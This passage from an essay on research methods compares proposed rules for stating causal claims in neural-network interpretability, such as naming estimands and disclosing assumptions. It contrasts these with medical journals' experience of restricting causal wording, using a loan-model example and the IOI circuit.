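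Karimi also anticipates the charge of tautology. The theorems describe an ideal, like the Bayes optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable category given the inputs. Nobody has this classifier for a realistic problem, but it sets the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach. The comparison is a good reason to treat the true causal model as a target, but not to call it necessary, because a classifier can be useful without being optimal.

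Progress towards one of the two ideals is also easier to measure. We can tell which of two classifiers is closer to the optimum by counting their mistakes on new cases. But if two causal models of borrowers fit the same records, we can't tell which is closer to the truth by collecting more records of the same kind. Researchers can compare causal models of a network, because they can intervene on the network and see which model predicts the results.

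Karimi admits that finding the true causal model may be as hard as the original problem of explanation, and recommends using partial models and checking how much the conclusions change if the model is slightly wrong. Karimi adds that explanations based on correlation may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns, biases or anomalies. The amount of causal knowledge an explanation needs therefore depends on its purpose. This makes the position much more plausible, but it becomes advice about which kind of explanation to choose rather than a condition on all explanations.

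Karimi doesn't prescribe wording, but researchers who aim for the ideal might rewrite the sentence about the loan model as: "The network approximately follows a causal model in which it refuses an application if the income is low or the credit history is short. This causal model correctly predicted the decision after 170 of our 200 changes to the activations." The reader can then see which causal model the claim refers to and how often that model's predictions were wrong.

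### Stating what the evidence cannot tell apart

Joshi and colleagues make the more modest request that authors name the estimand, the interventions that the claim concerns, and the "equivalence class", meaning all the hypotheses that the evidence cannot tell apart. They give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, what researchers can learn about a network depends on which interventions they have tried.

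One argument for rules about causal language is that words such as "mechanism" and "feature" stand for different quantities in different papers, so two teams may seem to disagree when they have measured different things. A method may also succeed in the laboratory and fail in use because the experiment tested something other than what the wording suggests.

Some ambiguity is harmless, depending on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that someone who wants to steer a model may only need to know which group of dimensions carries a concept, whereas someone who wants to edit its knowledge has to separate the individual elements. For the loan model, the estimand is

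P( approval | refused application, do(h_v = value from an approved application) )

where h_v is the value along the probe's direction. The estimate is 60 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for a random direction. The researchers could write: "Replacing the value along the probe's direction reversed 60 per cent of refusals, compared with 3 per cent for a random direction. The direction may carry something that merely accompanies low income, such as a postcode, and other directions might work as well." Joshi and colleagues' checklist also asks authors what variations they have tested and where the claim stops applying, so the researchers should add that all the applications came from one country and one year.

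Once a sentence states the estimand, the choice of verb matters little. Sorting claims by rung lacks this advantage, because the names of the rungs can be ambiguous too. In the full paper by Joshi and colleagues, a counterfactual concerns what the model would have done with the same prompt after a different intervention, but their conference abstract describes counterfactuals as "predictions of behaviour on unseen examples". These differ because a stable association can be enough to predict how a model will respond to new prompts. A reader who has the estimand does not need to know which sense of "counterfactual" is meant.

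### Disclosing the assumptions

Lin and Liu take their rule from economics. Economists still argue about causal claims, but they expect each other to state the assumptions behind them, so that critics know what to attack. Lin and Liu want the same from interpretability researchers, in whatever causal framework they use. They propose five requirements:

1. The abstract says whether the paper makes a causal claim or a claim about association.
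2. If the claim is causal, the abstract names the strategy that supports it.
3. The main text has a numbered list of assumptions, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, the authors test it, show how the conclusions change if it is false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. The authors discuss what would remain of their conclusions if key assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu's reason is that a validation score records what changed after an intervention but doesn't explain why the change is evidence for one mechanism rather than another. For example, if an ablation has no effect, the model may not use the property, or it may spread the property over many components, and the size of the effect doesn't show which.

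Under this rule, the researchers could still use the word "causes": "We claim, based on activation patching, that the low-income feature causes refusals. We assume (1) that the direction represents income and not something associated with it, and (2) that the patch does not work through a dormant pathway. To test the second assumption, we copied the whole component's activations instead of one direction, and the model approved 130 of the 200 applications. If the first assumption is false, the feature still causes refusals, but we have mislabeled it."

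Lin and Liu apply the rule to the IOI circuit. Under the rule, "Interpretability in the Wild" would have had to list the assumptions that the circuit contains every pathway for the task, that patching does not activate parallel pathways, and that the difference between the two names' logits captures the behaviour. The paper already reports that the circuit fails the hardest tests of completeness, so it would have had to report this result alongside the first assumption and state what remained of the causal claim without that assumption.

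### What happened when journals restricted the word

The medical journal JAMA has tried a simpler rule, telling authors that causal language "should be used only for randomized clinical trials" and counting "effect" and "efficacy" as causal. *Covariate selection strategies and estimands* (2025) reports a similar restriction at the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In AMA Style Insider's *The Use of Cause-and-Effect Language in the JAMA Network Journals*, a manuscript editor describes constantly having to remove causal wording from other kinds of study. Haber and colleagues attribute these rules to a common but mistaken belief that only randomised trials can support causal conclusions.

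Writing in the *American Journal of Public Health* in 2018, the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán criticised the practice of avoiding causal language in observational studies. Suppose researchers want to know whether a daily glass of wine affects the risk of heart disease over ten years. There are no randomised trials of drinking that long, so they compare drinkers and non-drinkers in existing data, but their question is still causal. Hernán argued that if they may only write about an "association", the question becomes ambiguous, which leads to mistakes in the analysis because estimating an effect requires different methods from estimating an association.

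Hernán would allow "causal effect" in the title, introduction, methods and discussion, but not in the results section, which should present the findings without interpreting them. To make the term precise, researchers should describe the randomised trial they would have run if they could. Ten epidemiologists replied in the same issue, in five commentaries and an editorial. Eight supported Hernán, and the other two, who co-wrote one of the commentaries, made sharp criticisms.

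Six years later, JAMA published a detailed case against its own rule, co-written by its editor in chief. In *Causal Inference About the Effects of Interventions From Observational Studies*, Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo (2024) argue that a ban makes studies harder to criticise. If a paper claims to report only an association, a critic has little basis for objecting that the people who took a drug were healthier to begin with. Yet readers usually hope for a causal conclusion and draw one anyway. The ban also treats randomisation as the only thing that matters, although a trial in which many patients drop out may be weak evidence of an effect.

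The medical editors would replace the ban with six questions. What is the causal question? What quantity, or estimand, would answer it? What is the study's design? What causal assumptions does it make? How can the data answer the question, in principle and in practice? Is a causal interpretation tenable? Joshi and colleagues also ask for the estimand, and Lin and Liu also ask for the assumptions. Experience with a ban thus led medical editors towards much the same requirements that interpretability researchers are now proposing.

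Authors also found ways round the restrictions. *Covariate selection strategies and estimands* reviewed 66 articles, 59 of which used the term "risk factor". Some gave it an implicitly causal meaning, for example by discussing risk factors as targets for action. Feeney, Islam and Kurth (2026), in *Improving causal inference research in general medical journals*, report that the BMJ now decides about causal wording case by case. They endorse Labrecque and Kezios's advice that authors with a causal question should report their answer as causal, state the necessary assumptions, and distinguish the true effect from their estimate of it. According to CAUSALab's *TARGET 2025 Guidelines Published in JAMA*, JAMA itself published guidance in September 2025 on reporting observational studies that imitate a randomised trial.

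Hernán also asks authors to say what they mean by "cause", so Hernán's argument is not an objection to that request. But both of the narrower proposals for AI research let authors avoid the requirements by rewording their claims, much as the old medical practice did. Under Joshi and colleagues' checklist, authors whose claim is too strong must either do more experiments or weaken the claim, for instance by replacing "implements" with "correlates with". Lin and Liu say that papers without a causal claim can avoid their requirements by describing their findings in other terms. An author could therefore change the verb but keep a title and a conclusion that make sense only if the relationship is causal.

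The experiment by Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues suggests that this would work, because vaguer wording improved readers' opinion of a study without stopping them from drawing policy conclusions. Lin and Liu's first requirement helps, since the abstract must say which kind of claim the paper makes, and they do not accept wording that fits both. Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues also strongly discourage the opposite shortcut of replacing "predicts" with "causes" in a finished manuscript. They want researchers to think about the causal question from the start.

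### How precise a causal claim has to be

Hernán's standard is controversial because it makes a causal claim depend on a well-defined intervention. In an earlier paper on obesity, Hernán and Sarah Taubman questioned whether "obesity shortens life" has a definite meaning. People can lose weight by exercising or by eating less, and each may affect their health in other ways. On this view, researchers should estimate the effect of a particular change in diet or exercise, not the effect of obesity.

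Social epidemiologists object that this would rule out some of their most important questions. They consider estimates of the effect of race on health imperfect but meaningful, even though nobody can specify an intervention on a person's race. A later philosophical criticism is that researchers can never specify an intervention completely. One of Hernán's examples of a well-defined intervention was an hour of exercise a day, but running and weightlifting may have different effects, and researchers don't know in advance which further details will matter. Requiring a complete specification would therefore make every causal claim about people meaningless, but if a partial one is enough, the claim about obesity may be meaningful too.

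The same criticism compares Hernán's standard to logical positivism, the philosophical movement that held that a factual statement is meaningless unless we know what observations would verify it. We can say that a dog bit us without being able to define "dog". Similarly, we can talk about a real causal relationship before we can describe it precisely, and improve the description as we learn more.

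Pearl addressed the obesity debate in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018). In a structural causal model, do(obesity = no) replaces one equation and has a definite result, whether or not anyone knows how to carry out the intervention. But the result depends on the model's equations, so the researcher has to defend them.

Hernán's standard is easier to meet in neural networks in one respect. "Set this activation to 2" fully describes an intervention, and every way of carrying it out gives the same result. "Remove this attention head" is more like "lose weight", because the IOI circuit's score depended heavily on what replaced the missing output. "Stop the model from recognising that the request is harmful" is even less specific.

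The requirement to name the intervention is very useful, and it is more practical for networks than for people. But the critics are right that a claim can be true and informative without naming the intervention. Readers learned something from "These heads contribute to the task" before anyone had compared different kinds of ablation. An editor could reasonably call such a claim incomplete and ask for the missing details, without calling it meaningless.

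### Success without an explanation

According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and other interpretability researchers proposed in 2025 to judge methods by what they achieve and avoid most arguments about mechanisms. They recommend proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks chosen so that success on them would advance a larger goal. For a company that wants to detect harmful requests, the proxy task might be to classify a set of labelled prompts. A probe that classifies 95 per cent of them correctly is a success, whether or not the model uses the information the probe reads.

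Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a proxy task is evidence about the larger goal only if it rules out explanations that would not carry over. Suppose 95 per cent of the harmful prompts in the test are long and 95 per cent of the harmless ones are short. A probe that detects only length would be right 95 per cent of the time. If half the prompts of each kind are long when the company uses the probe, it would be right only half the time. Joshi and colleagues cite real failures under changed conditions, including probes trained on the features of sparse autoencoders, and edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone paraphrases the prompt.

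A pragmatist can accept all this and add short harmful prompts to the test, which would expose the bad probe without any theory of how the model works. But this remedy only covers changes that somebody has thought of. For other changes, it would help to know why the probe succeeds, although causal evidence doesn't guarantee success under new conditions either, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge in their refusal example. Stating the estimand shows users which conditions nobody has tested, but they still have to test them.

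The pragmatists' position counts against requiring every explanation to give the true causal model, since a method can succeed without one. It matters less for the rules about wording. A company can report how often a monitor catches bad behaviour without claiming anything about causes inside the model. But if the monitor labels some activations "the user is testing me", people will want to know whether that label only predicts what the model does next, or whether changing those activations would change what it does.

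### Ordinary words and other frameworks

Defenders of ordinary usage can argue that people use "cause" successfully without defining it, so researchers should be able to as well. This is a good reply to anyone who calls undefined causal claims meaningless. But "low income caused the refusal" can be about the form, the network or the applicant's life, and evidence for one of these claims may not be evidence for another. A few extra words are often enough to make the meaning clear, such as "changing only the income on the form would have changed the decision".

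Another objection is that people explain some things in ways that structural causal models cannot express. Karimi discusses this view with examples from everyday reasoning. People understand moving objects in terms of mass and friction, and may ask what would have happened if an object had not been there, or if a "reasonable person" had acted instead. Such questions are hard to express by setting a variable to a value. Karimi suggests that more abstract causal models might help, but accepts that the question is open and that explanations for people may need other tools.

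Some useful answers make no causal claim. A bank might ask what groups its applicants fall into, and a program that puts similar applicants together could give a good answer. Karimi includes this kind of analysis under the first of the six questions. But an answer to that question only has to match the distribution of the data, and the coin examples show that a false causal model can match it perfectly.

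Researchers can also make causal claims without Pearl's equations. Many statisticians use potential outcomes, writing Yᵢ(1) and Yᵢ(0) for what would happen to person i with and without a treatment. Karimi accepts this framework as an alternative, but considers it better suited to average effects, such as how sleeping eight hours instead of four affects people's mood, than to what one person's mood would have been today after eight hours. The notation can express that individual outcome as Yᵢ(8), where i stands for that person today, but it doesn't include equations for calculating it.

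Pietro Barbiero and colleagues proposed another approach in 2026, based on symmetry. If two descriptions of a network's internals correspond to the same behaviour, an explanation should not depend on which one the researcher chose. For example, renumbering the neurons should not change the explanation. Joshi and colleagues regard this approach as complementary to theirs. They object that it does not yet specify which practical failures to expect when an explanation breaks a symmetry, and that preferring symmetries people find natural could hide important structure. The estimand rule is compatible with either framework, and Joshi and colleagues use potential outcomes in their example about refusal.

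### Which objections apply to which rules

One proposed rule bans the word "cause" in certain types of study. Another lets authors use the word if they state what they mean by it. The objections affect these rules differently.

| Objection | Ban outside randomised trials | True causal model | Estimand | Disclosed assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the word hides the causal question | yes | no | only if authors just weaken the verb | only if authors just call the paper descriptive |
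| Nobody can specify an intervention completely | no | yes, if people have to meet the ideal | only if vague claims count as meaningless | no, authors can disclose what is vague |
| Success on a task is enough | no | yes | only where authors also explain the success | only where authors make a causal claim |
| Some explanations are not causal | no | yes | no, an estimand can describe an association | no, the rule covers only causal claims |
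| Other frameworks can express causal claims | no | partly, though Karimi accepts them | no | no |
| Authors may fill in the form without thinking | no | no | yes | yes |

Lin and Liu raise the last objection themselves, that disclosure could become an empty form. They recommend that reviewers distinguish real assumptions and tests from a routine checklist. That may be difficult, because the coders in their audit often disagreed about what counts as a stated assumption. Lin and Liu also consider the complaint that formal disclosure is premature in a young field. They reply that researchers already rely on these assumptions whenever they interpret an intervention, so the rule only requires them to write the assumptions down.

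One way to tell whether an assumption can be checked is to ask what result would make the author withdraw it. "We assume that our intervention isolates the relevant pathway" could appear in any paper on activation patching, and it gives a reviewer nothing to check. The researchers studying the loan model could instead write, "We assume that the direction encodes income and not postcode, and would withdraw this assumption if the patch worked equally well between applicants with the same income but different postcodes." Any reviewer with access to the model could then run the experiment.
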